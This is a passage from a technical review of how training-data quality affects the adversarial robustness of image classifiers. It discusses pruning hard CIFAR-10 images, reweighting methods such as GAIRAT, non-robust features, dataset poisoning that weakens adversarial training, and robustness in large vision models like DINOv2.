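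Here $f_t$ is the network at epoch $t$, $T$ is the number of epochs, $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $y$ is the label. If training lasts 160 epochs and the network classifies the attacked image correctly in 120 of them, the image scores 0.75.

The raw score depends heavily on how long the network trains, because with enough training it fits almost every image. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the images' ranking by score. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, ten times on all of CIFAR-10 and averaged each image's rank over the ten runs. The ranking stayed similar when they changed the random starting weights, the form of adversarial training or the type of network, so it seems to depend largely on the images themselves.

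Images at the bottom of the ranking tend to look ambiguous. After an attack with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size, they show clear features of another class, while images at the top still clearly show features of their own class. Dong and colleagues say labelling mistakes do not explain the low rankings. They inspected samples and cite evidence that benchmark datasets contain few wrong labels.

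They also split CIFAR-10 into a high-ranked and a low-ranked half, with the same number of images per class in each. Ordinary training reached higher natural accuracy on the low-ranked half, but adversarial training reached much higher robust accuracy on the high-ranked half.

### Removing the lowest-ranked images

In their main experiment, Dong and colleagues removed a growing share of the training images, from the bottom of the ranking or at random, and trained a network from scratch each time. The two training sets were the same size at every step, so any difference in results must come from which images remained. They kept the best version of each network, as Rice and colleagues recommend, and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255.

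Random removal lowered robust accuracy quickly. With PGD training, by contrast, they could remove the lowest-ranked 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet and lose less than one point. Removing a smaller share sometimes raised robust accuracy slightly, as these CIFAR-10 results show:

| Training method | Budget in training | All images | Without the lowest-ranked 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
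| PGD | 8/255 | 48.12% | 48.24% |
| PGD | 12/255 | 48.95% | 49.22% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 48.18% | 49.35% |
| TRADES | 12/255 | 45.40% | 46.85% |

The gains with PGD training are too small to mean much. The gains with TRADES exceed one point, about as much as softened labels added in the previous section. It is safer to conclude that 10,000 of the 50,000 training images contributed nothing to this network's robustness. Natural accuracy fell without them in three of the four settings.

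Other groups have found similar effects. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) reports that dropping the 60% of MNIST images with the highest loss made models more robust. *Less is More* (2023) removes data to save time and reports training up to 3.44 times as fast on CIFAR-10 with similar or better robust accuracy.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a much larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and removed images only late in training. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. They used a different strong attack (Adaptive Auto Attack), so these figures are not directly comparable with those of Dong and colleagues. The benefit peaked when they removed about 20% of the images and shrank when they removed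 more. It also shrank when the attacker was limited to smaller changes to the images. At a limit of 2/255, removing the hardest 10% slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 83.04% to 82.70%.

### Hard images and robust overfitting

Dong and colleagues found that removing hard images had a clearer effect on robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the overfitting vanished once they had removed the lowest-ranked 30% or so of images with PGD training, or about 50% with TRADES. Ordinary overfitting, by contrast, tends to get worse with a smaller training set. When they removed images at random, robust overfitting usually remained, whatever the size of the training set.

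The timing of robust overfitting also fits this account. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked CIFAR-10 images by their average loss over training and divided them into ten groups of increasing difficulty. The loss fell fastest on the easy groups early in training and on the hard groups later, when the robust test error rose. They also trained separate networks on only the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest images. The network trained on the easiest images showed no robust overfitting, the one trained on random images did, and adversarial training on the hardest images failed.

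Lee and colleagues trained a network adversarially on only the 10,000 hardest images, and it reached 8.68% robust accuracy, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Training on the 10,000 easiest images gave 39.56%. With ordinary training, the two sets gave almost the same natural accuracy, 77.60% and 78.46%. The hard images therefore contain plenty of information about their classes, but that information apparently doesn't survive an attack.

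A network can still fit such images by memorising them. When Lee and colleagues included the hardest 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a tenth of the set, in adversarial training, the network eventually classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack. When it trained on only the other 45,000, it classified none of the hardest images correctly. Giving the hardest images random labels left robust test accuracy about the same, so their correct labels had contributed almost nothing to robustness. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest images, by contrast, lowered robust test accuracy throughout training.

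To explain why fitting these images harms the network's performance on others, Dong and colleagues suggest that an attack on an ambiguous image can create genuine features of another class, especially once the network is fairly robust. If the attack makes a ship look like an airplane and the network is trained to label it "ship", the network partly unlearns what an airplane looks like. To test this, they continued training an adversarially trained network with attacks aimed mainly at the airplane class. Robust accuracy on airplanes dropped markedly, while the other classes were much less affected. Attacks aimed at automobiles or ships had the same effect on those classes. When they repeated the experiment with only high-ranked images, the differences were insignificant.

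Liu and colleagues offer a second explanation, which needs no ambiguity. They analyse a linear classifier with two classes and several groups of examples. An example's position is its label (+1 or −1) times a signal of strength $r$ along a fixed direction, plus random noise in every direction. Hard groups have a small $r$. If the classifier trains on group $l$ and faces an attacker with Euclidean budget ε, its test error is

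$$R = \sum_k p_k\,\Phi\bigl(r_k\,g(r_l) - \varepsilon\bigr),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of test examples from group $k$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The function $g$ grows with $r_l$ and reflects how closely the learned direction matches the true one. Suppose all the test examples have $r = 2$. With $g = 0.9$, the error is 3.6% without an attack and 21.2% at ε = 1. With $g = 0.5$, it is 15.9% and 50%. The attack widens the gap from about 12 points to about 29, even though every training label is correct.

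Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks when they estimated an upper bound on how sharply a network's output can change with its input. At a budget of 8/255, the bound was 39 times as high for the network trained on the 10,000 hardest images as for the one trained on the easiest.

*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) appears to contradict these findings. Yu and colleagues removed CIFAR-10 images according to their current loss. Removing images with a large loss, starting at epoch 100, did not prevent robust overfitting, but removing those with a small loss did. They conclude that the overfitting comes from images on which the attack has become too weak to challenge the network.

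Much of the conflict comes from what counts as a "small" loss. Yu and colleagues found that the damage came mainly from images whose loss was larger before the learning rate was cut and became small afterwards. The network fits these images late, which is also when Liu and colleagues saw it fit the hard groups. An image can have a high average loss over training but a very low loss at the end, because the network has memorised it by then. But this doesn't explain why removing large-loss images at epoch 100 failed to help. A single epoch's loss may be a poor guide to which images the network will memorise next, but none of these papers compares the two selections image by image.

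### Robustness that disappears under a better attack

If hard images sit close to the decision boundary, it seems natural to give them more attention. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes a method, GAIRAT, based on this idea. A network has limited capacity, the argument goes, and should spend it on the images that an attacker can most easily push across the boundary. GAIRAT counts the PGD steps κ needed to make the network misclassify an image and multiplies the image's loss by a weight. In the version that Dong and colleagues tested, the weight before rescaling is

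$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\bigl(5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\bigr)}{2},$$

where $K$ is the maximum number of steps. With $K = 10$, an image that falls at the third step gets a weight of 0.98 and one that falls at the eighth gets 0.0025, about 400 times less. An image that withstands all ten steps hardly counts at all. As *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the procedure, GAIRAT then rescales the weights to average 1, and it starts with a period in which all images count equally.

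A related method, MART, modifies TRADES. It multiplies the penalty for changing the prediction under attack by one minus the probability that the network gives the correct class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 95%, the factor is 0.05, and at 20% it is 0.8.

Dong and colleagues trained both methods with their recommended settings on CIFAR-10 and tested them with several attacks, all at 8/255:

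| Attack | Plain PGD training | GAIRAT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.07% | 59.51% | 52.56% | 53.81% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 51.04% | 59.33% | 51.75% | 53.39% |
| Square Attack | 56.19% | 41.98% | 55.20% | 52.76% |
| AutoAttack | 48.12% | 32.34% | 48.58% | 46.57% |

Under PGD, GAIRAT scores more than seven points higher than plain adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it scores almost 16 points lower. MART also goes from slightly above TRADES to slightly below it. Running PGD for a hundred times as many steps would not have revealed the problem, since this lowered GAIRAT's score by only 0.18 points. Square Attack does reveal it. This attack uses no gradients, so it should normally be weaker than PGD, as it is against plain adversarial training and TRADES. However, it is slightly stronger than PGD against MART and much stronger against GAIRAT. The large difference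 for GAIRAT probably means that the gradients are pointing PGD in the wrong direction. Dong and colleagues note that *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) made similar observations.

Their explanation is again ambiguity. When images of two classes lie very near the boundary, the regions that an attacker can reach from them may overlap. The model is then trained to give different answers for nearly identical inputs, which distorts the loss surface that PGD climbs. To test this, Dong and colleagues added low-ranked images to a set of 10,000 high-ranked ones and measured the gap between PGD and AutoAttack results. Adding low-ranked airplanes or ships alone widened the gap only a little, but adding both, which often share a background and a shape, widened it substantially. Adding airplanes and horses together did not, and neither did adding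 high-ranked airplanes and ships. These results support the explanation for plain adversarial training, but they don't establish that the same thing happens in GAIRAT, whose weights also leave most easy images with almost no influence.

The effect can mislead anyone who studies data quality with PGD alone into concluding that hard images are useful. In five repeated runs, networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 scored about two points higher under PGD than networks trained without the lowest-ranked 20% of images. Under Square Attack the difference was within the noise, and under AutoAttack it could reverse.

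### EasyCore and the size of the attack

A more recent method uses the opposite policy to GAIRAT. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, want a coreset, a small part of a dataset that can stand in for the whole, and their method, EasyCore, fills it with easy images. They measure difficulty by the average input gradient norm:

$$\mathrm{AIGN}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl\|\nabla_x\, \ell_i(x,y)\bigr\|_2,$$

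where $\ell_i$ is the loss at epoch $i$ and $N$ is the number of epochs. The gradient here is taken with respect to the pixels, so its size tells how much a small change to the image can raise the loss. It is also the quantity that PGD follows.

EasyCore trains one network, saves a copy after every epoch and computes the gradient norm of each image for each copy. It then averages each image's norms across the copies and keeps the share of images with the lowest averages. Ramesh and colleagues found similar scores with two types of network, which suggests that a developer can rank a dataset once and reuse the ranking.

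The abstract reports improvements of up to 7% with ordinary training and 5% with TRADES, but the attacks behind these figures differ greatly in size. For networks with ordinary training, the attack budget on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is 8/2550 (0.8/255), a tenth of the usual size and less than one brightness level. A standard image file stores only whole levels, so it could not record a change this small. For networks trained with TRADES, the budget on these datasets is the usual 8/255.

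| Training | Dataset and share kept | Attack budget | EasyCore | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10, 20% | 0.8/255 | 51.71% | 54.53% |
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10, 60% | 0.8/255 | 56.11% | 49.51% |
| Ordinary | CIFAR-100, 60% | 0.8/255 | 31.88% | 24.45% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10, 60% | 8/255 | 48.01% | 46.27% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-100, 20% | 8/255 | 19.90% | 14.05% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-100, 60% | 8/255 | 25.53% | 22.40% |
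| TRADES | ImageNet-100, 40% | 4/255 | 51.66% | 52.76% |

In the TRADES rows, which are the ones to compare with the rest of the literature, EasyCore fairly consistently outperformed random selection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its advantage was largest when the developer kept few images. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, EasyCore did better than random selection when keeping 5% or 20% of the images but slightly worse at 40%.

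Ramesh and colleagues also beat an earlier coreset method that chooses new images every 20 epochs. That method reached only 17.51% with 60% of CIFAR-100, but it is a weak baseline because random selection did better.

All these tests use PGD with 20 steps, not AutoAttack. Given what Dong and colleagues found, that probably understates EasyCore's advantage over random selection, because a random subset keeps its share of hard images and PGD tends to overestimate the robustness of networks trained on them. The larger limitation is that Ramesh and colleagues give no results for adversarial training on the full datasets. They compare EasyCore with all of CIFAR-10 only under ordinary training and at the tiny budget, where it made the network more robust on easy images. Their experiments show that easy images are a good choice for a developer who must discard part of the data, but not that discarding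 data makes an adversarially trained network more robust than keeping everything.

### Keeping hard images but treating them differently

Several methods keep the hard images but reduce their influence instead of deleting them. Lee and colleagues soften each image's label in proportion to its difficulty, so the easiest image keeps its full label. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, this raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03%, while removing the hardest 10% of images gave 52.56%. Spreading the same total smoothing evenly over all images gave 51.99%, hardly any improvement, which matches the weak results for ordinary label smoothing. The method also outperformed removal on CIFAR-100 and two other datasets.

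Liu and colleagues reversed GAIRAT's policy by giving hard images less weight. They applied this to a fast form of adversarial training that reuses each image's attack from the previous epoch. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.15%, compared with a published 44.48% for the original method. Replacing the fixed labels with a running average of the network's own predictions worked much better, reaching 51.17%.

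Another option is to attack only selected images. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack a quarter of the images in each batch, favouring those near the decision boundary, and also train on the whole batch unaltered. They measure closeness by the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. On CIFAR-10, this gave 40.25% robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 38.02% when they attacked every image and 30.23% when they attacked a random quarter.

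Ye and colleagues choose images to attack with a probability inversely proportional to the absolute size of the margin. Their method therefore concentrates on uncertain images and rarely attacks those that are very easy or that the network gets badly wrong, since the latter have large negative margins. This conflicts less with the removal experiments than it first seems to, although Dong and colleagues would discard the images near the boundary.

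Ye and colleagues' figures still need caution. They list AutoAttack among their tests but report only PGD results, and PGD can badly overrate methods that favour images near the boundary, as it did with GAIRAT. Their baseline is also weak. Dong and colleagues' plain adversarial training, using a network of about the same size, reached 51.04% under a 1,000-step attack, 13 points above that baseline. The time saving was modest, with training taking 199 minutes instead of 256.

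The experiment that led to MART clarifies the difference between keeping an image in the training set and attacking it. According to *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the researchers trained a network adversarially, then picked out the 13% of training images it misclassified and an equal number it classified correctly. When they kept the misclassified images in the training set but stopped attacking them, robustness dropped drastically. Doing the same with the correctly classified images made little difference.

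Dong and colleagues, by contrast, lost nothing when they removed the lowest-ranked 20%. The two results are compatible if training on a hard image without attacking it is worse than leaving it out. Lee and colleagues found that networks learn hard images easily in ordinary training, so a network trained on them unattacked can fit them using patterns that an attacker can erase, and will then use the same patterns on other images. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

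### Larger networks and larger datasets

Most of the evidence for removing hard images comes from small networks trained on 50,000 images or fewer. Dong and colleagues also tested a wider type of network at different depths, training with a perturbation budget of 12/255. Removing the lowest-ranked 20% of images helped less as the network got deeper, and it did harm with WideResNet-34-10. A larger network can presumably learn the hard images without doing as much worse on other images.

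Lee and colleagues did see a benefit with a network almost as deep, but they removed the hard images only around the first cut in the learning rate, just before memorisation sets in. That timing may explain the difference, as may their smaller training budget. The timing explanation also fits a finding by Liu and colleagues, who trained on more and more images, starting with the easiest. Adding harder images helped only if training stopped early.

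More data also changes the result. In *PUMA*, Maroto and Frossard (2024) added a million generated images to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES. Removing the hardest images gave better robustness than removing random ones in the first 100 to 150 epochs, but not by the end of training. Final robust accuracy was 58.57% with all the images, 58.40% without the 12% that a reference network had misclassified in every epoch, and 57.40% without the easiest 22%. Maroto and Frossard measured robustness with a single strong attack instead of AutoAttack, so only the differences between these figures are of interest here.

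They explain the change with a simple model in which a "teacher" separates two classes with a flat boundary and a "student" has to learn it from labelled examples. If an example lies closer to the teacher's boundary than the attack budget, the attack can push it across, and its label becomes wrong. Removing the examples nearest the boundary avoids these wrong labels but leaves the student with less information about exactly where the boundary lies. This loss hardly matters when there are few examples, but when there are many it does as much harm as the wrong labels did, or more. Removing the easiest examples alone also does harm, because it raises the share of wrong labels among the rest. In this model, the best policy was to remove both the examples that the attack can push across and the very easy ones.

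This did not work on photographs, where nobody knows the true boundary between classes. Removing the hardest 12% and the easiest 22% gave a robust accuracy of 58.39%, about the same as removing a random 22% (58.27%). Maroto and Frossard therefore keep the hard images and attack each one only as far as its estimated distance from the boundary. If the reference network already misclassifies an image, they change it in the direction that lowers the loss. When they used this rule and removed the easiest images, robust accuracy stayed at 58.53% while natural accuracy rose. On a harder dataset, 100 classes from ImageNet-21K, the rule lowered robust accuracy from 14.56% to 13.05%, and also removing the easiest 10% lowered it further, to 7.22%.

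In one comparison, Maroto and Frossard reduced the budget to 1/255 for the images that the reference network never got right, and robust accuracy rose by about half a point. This seems to conflict with the experiment behind MART, in which hard images needed the full attack. The two groups of hard images are similar in size but not identical. A network may still be able to learn an image that it misclassifies at one point in training, but it probably can't learn one that it misclassifies in every epoch. The million generated images may also supply enough robust patterns to make up for a few fragile ones.

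### Is "low quality" a circular label?

Learning stability measures how often adversarial training fails on an image, so it would be circular to label images low-quality by this measure and then report that adversarial training does badly on them. Some of the evidence is open to this objection. Dong and colleagues show that other measures of difficulty, such as the network's confidence and the smallest change that fools it, agree with their ranking, but they calculated these from the same ten training runs. Lee and colleagues' theory assumes that hard images contain no robust features, which implies that each additional hard image shifts the network's weight from robust patterns to memorised ones.

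The objection does not apply to the removal experiments, because they measure performance on test images that were not used in the ranking. The ranking did not guarantee their outcome, which was different in ordinary training, where the low-ranked half of CIFAR-10 produced the more accurate network. The experiment with random labels is also informative, because an image that is hard to learn might still have taught the network something through its correct label.

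The experiments can't establish that the fault lies in the images. The same photograph may harm a small network but help a large one, and it may help both in ordinary training, so "low quality" describes a combination of image, network and training method. A ranking based on how often people disagree about a photograph would not depend on the network or the training method. Dong and colleagues instead looked at samples from the two ends of their list.

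CIFAR-10's test images come from the same source as its training images and presumably include a similar share of hard ones. Under attack, a network usually misclassifies hard test images whether or not it trained on similar ones, so removing hard training images lowers average robust accuracy only slightly. Removing them could lower it more in settings where unusual inputs are common.

Removing the lowest-ranked fifth of the images made WideResNet-34-10 less robust, which also suggests that the ranking puts both ambiguous and atypical images near the bottom. A larger network can learn rare images, though its extra capacity doesn't make ambiguous ones clearer. Some of the removed images were therefore probably atypical examples worth keeping, and learning stability alone cannot distinguish them from ambiguous ones.

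## Robustness from data without adversarial training

Most of the removal experiments combined better data with adversarial training. EasyCore made an ordinarily trained network more robust, but the attack budget was a tenth of the usual size. At the usual budget, ordinary training on good data gives no protection on CIFAR-10. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) gave an 18-layer network ordinary training on the unaltered dataset. It reached 94.23% natural accuracy but 0% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD.

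### Accurate patterns that an attacker can reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial vulnerability to patterns in correctly labelled photographs that predict the class well but can be reversed by a small change to the image. Training a network only for accuracy does not favour the features people use, such as ears and wings, over these patterns.

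For two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero over the data. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after the attacker has made the worst change that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl[\,\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

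A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust.

Tao and colleagues use a simplified dataset in which the effect is easy to calculate. Each example has one strong measurement, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and many weak measurements, which average only +η and −η. Every measurement also has independent random noise with standard deviation σ. Take 300 weak measurements, with η = 0.1 and σ = 1/3, and let the attacker move every measurement by up to 0.2:

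| Classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong measurement | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Uses all measurements, weighted by their averages | Almost 100% | 0.05% |

Under attack, the strong measurement still averages 0.8 in the right direction, but each of the 300 weak ones averages 0.1 in the wrong direction, and together they outweigh it. The most accurate classifier is the fragile one, even though every label in this dataset is correct.

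### Learning from labels that look wrong

To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could predict the label. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, then chose a random target class for each training image. They altered each image slightly until the network assigned it to its target class, and relabelled it as that class. The Euclidean size of each change was at most 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, or about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly over the image.

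To a person, the result looks like a set of ordinary photographs with random labels. But a new network trained on it reached 63.3% accuracy on the unaltered, correctly labelled test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original images.

The alterations may also have made each image look very slightly like its new class, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this leak can account for a small amount of test accuracy. In another version of the experiment, they therefore gave every image of a class the same wrong label, that of the next class on the list, so all airplanes were labelled as automobiles. A network that learned to recognise airplanes by their wings would then call every test airplane an automobile, so relying on visible features would lower its score. The network trained on these images still reached 43.7% test accuracy. On a version of ImageNet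 with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones.

The same idea explains why an attack made for one network often fools another, because networks trained on similar photographs learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on images with the fixed wrong labels. Attacks on the original network more often fooled the types that reached higher test accuracy.

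Fragile features probably don't fully explain adversarial examples. Other researchers have constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Removing every fragile feature from the training data might not remove these blind spots.

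### Rebuilding the images around robust features

If fragile features in the data cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues built such a dataset as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10.
2. Feed it a training image and record the values in its last layer before the output.
3. Take a different training image, chosen at random, and adjust its pixels in 1,000 small steps until it produces nearly the same values.
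4. Give the adjusted image the label of the image from step 2.

The randomly chosen image brings its own fragile features with it, but these have no relation to the new label, so a network gains nothing by learning them. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. They measured robust accuracy at two Euclidean budgets:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
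|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The rebuilt images gave a large improvement over the originals, but at a budget of 0.5 they provided less than a third of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. They also gave lower natural accuracy. Because the procedure begins with an adversarially trained network, later users can skip adversarial training, but someone must still do it first.

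### Optimised images and overconfident networks

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tried to construct a robust dataset without an adversarially trained network. They optimise the training images themselves, which would normally mean retraining a network after every adjustment. To avoid this, they use kernel regression, whose predictions have an exact formula:

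$$\hat f(x) = K(x, X)\,K(X, X)^{-1}\,Y.$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the training images and labels, and $K$ measures the similarity between images. With a suitable $K$, the formula describes an infinitely wide neural network. In each round, Tsilivis and colleagues attack a batch of real images with PGD, then adjust the training images and labels to reduce the error on that batch. The optimised images look much like the originals and can be used to train an ordinary network.

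Tsilivis and colleagues compared their images with images rebuilt by the method of Ilyas and colleagues and with adversarial training on the originals. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Training | Natural accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, three convolutional layers | Ordinary, optimised images | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
| Small, three convolutional layers | Ordinary, rebuilt images | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% |
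| Small, three convolutional layers | Adversarial, original images | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| VGG11 | Ordinary, optimised images | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% |
| VGG11 | Ordinary, rebuilt images | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% |
| VGG11 | Adversarial, original images | 69.69% | 24.88% | 24.09% |

Training on the optimised images appears to give twice the robustness of adversarial training when measured with PGD, but AutoAttack removes essentially all of that advantage. The networks become overconfident, which makes PGD fail as Croce and Hein described. The small network trained on optimised images scored 66.33% against AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, but only 0.03% against the gradient-free Square Attack.

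The timing supports the same conclusion. On the optimised CIFAR-10 images, the small network's accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs, when its training loss had already reached zero. By then, further training mostly made the network more confident. Researchers had usually seen this failure in defences that changed the network, for example by adding random components, but here the training data alone caused it.

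The rebuilt images of Ilyas and colleagues still seem to give some real protection against very small changes, but much less than the original figures implied. Ilyas and colleagues had attacked their own network with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a different loss, and its accuracy fell by no more than two points. Tsilivis and colleagues tested other networks and chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy under PGD, which may have favoured overconfident networks. They also tested the dataset Ilyas and colleagues had published, using nearly the same Euclidean budgets. At a budget of about 0.5, AutoAttack reduced the best of four networks to 6.94% accuracy. At about 0.25, that network had 26.33% accuracy and the others had 7% to 10%. The experiments with wrong-looking labels are unaffected, because they measure only natural accuracy.

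### Altered training images that weaken adversarial training

An attacker can sabotage a dataset by strengthening its fragile features. Tao and colleagues change each training image by at most 8/255 in the direction that makes its correct label easier to predict. The labels stay correct and the changes are hard to see.

The simplified dataset shows why this works. Suppose the saboteur shifts every measurement by 0.2 towards the correct class. The strong measurement now averages 1.2 and each weak one 0.3. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 subtracts the same amount, which returns the averages to their original values of 1.0 and 0.1. The best classifier for this training problem is therefore the one that scored 0.05% under attack. A training budget of 0.3 would reduce the weak averages to zero, and the classifier would use only the strong measurement.

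In general, Tao and colleagues prove that doubling the training budget is enough to counter any such alteration. An altered image lies within ε of the original, so every image that a later attacker can reach from the original lies within 2ε of the altered one. On CIFAR-10, a smaller increase worked:

| Training images | Budget in adversarial training | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
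| Original | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Altered | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Altered | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

A developer who checked the labels and measured natural accuracy would conclude that the altered dataset was better. Using a larger training budget restores robustness but lowers natural accuracy by eight points. Dong and colleagues found that a larger budget also slightly improved robustness on unaltered CIFAR-10, so the 48.63% robust accuracy reached on the altered images doesn't show that they are better than the originals.

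The sabotage requires control of most of the dataset. When Tao and colleagues altered a fifth of the images, accuracy under PGD was 50.56%, almost the same as the 50.63% with none altered. When they altered nine tenths, it fell to 41.51%, but training on the clean tenth alone gave 30.65%, so the altered images still helped. The realistic danger is a dataset from a single untrustworthy supplier. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) warns that automatic pipelines that collect images from unverified websites are open to poisoning in general. However, a saboteur who controls a small share of those websites would have little success with this attack.

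### How DINOv2's developers chose its images

These experiments use small datasets, and a network might learn more stable features from hundreds of millions of varied photographs. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a family of image encoders of the same name on a large, carefully selected dataset, without labels or adversarial training. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that other software can use. DINOv2 learns to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image and to predict features of patches hidden from it.

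Oquab and colleagues selected its training images in several steps:

1. They collected 1.2 billion different images from web pages, after filtering out unsafe content and blurring faces.
2. They removed near-duplicates, along with images nearly identical to any in the test sets they planned to use.
3. They assembled existing curated datasets as seeds, including the ImageNet training images, a set of landmark photographs and several collections of finely divided categories.
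4. They used an earlier encoder to measure how similar each web image was to each seed image.
5. For large seed datasets, they usually took the four nearest web images to each seed image. For small ones, they sampled from the group of similar web images that each seed image belonged to.

The procedure produced a set of 142 million images, about an eighth the size of the web collection. The images had no labels to check, and no step targeted ambiguous photographs. The procedure mainly improves coverage by reducing repetition, keeping a few common subjects from dominating, and retrieving more images like those in the seed datasets. Because ImageNet was one of those datasets, the procedure also makes the training data more like the images researchers usually use to test such models.

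DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, scaled up the same approach. Its developers selected 1.689 billion images from a pool of about 17 billion, according to *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026). *DINOv3* (2025) reports gains over DINOv2 of 10 points on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and 13 points on a set of deliberately difficult photographs. Neither set of test images was altered to fool the model being tested.

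### Thirty-six models under six kinds of attack

At ETH Zurich, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared DINOv2 with other large vision models. They tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with six kinds of attack:

- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles laid over the image
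- semi-transparent patterns of polygons
- the main object cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital corruption at five levels of severity
- ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes

All six are black-box attacks, which don't use the model's weights or gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of images that the model classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it, and averaged it over the six kinds. The images in ImageNet-R have no unaltered counterparts, so the team estimated the rate there from the drop in accuracy relative to ordinary photographs of the same classes.

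On average, the success rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. But larger models usually train on larger datasets (the correlation was 0.59), so each figure includes part of the other effect. A joint fit separates them:

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

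Going from the study's smallest dataset to its largest would lower the success rate by about 13 points according to the separate fit, but by only 2 according to the joint one.

The largest DINOv2 model, DINOv2-G, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. The joint formula predicts about 20% for a model of its size and training data, so something else must have helped. Zimmerli and colleagues point to curation. But SigLIP2-SO400, a model of almost the same size trained on image-caption pairs, nearly matched DINOv2-G, although the formula predicts about 19% for it. Its training set had about 155 times as many images, and they were less carefully curated. So even if curation explains DINOv2-G's result, it isn't the only way to reach a similar rate.

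DINOv2 also differs from the other models in ways unrelated to curation. Oquab and colleagues credit its general performance to a better training recipe, a larger model, more data and distillation, in which they trained the smaller versions to imitate the largest. In the evaluation, DINOv2 used a classifier fitted to ImageNet. The CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, received no ImageNet training and instead chose the best match among phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

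The same problem affects another comparison in the study. For a given success rate, models trained on web-crawled datasets needed about 30 times as much data as the others. Many of the web-crawled models were CLIP models, so the gap reflects how Zimmerli and colleagues tested them as well as the effect of unselected data.

### Four CLIP models of the same size

An appendix to the study comes closer to isolating the data. It compares four CLIP models of the type ViT-L/14, a transformer that reads an image in patches of 14 × 14 pixels. All four have 428 million parameters, learned from images and captions, and took the same test without ImageNet training. They differ in how their developers chose the data:

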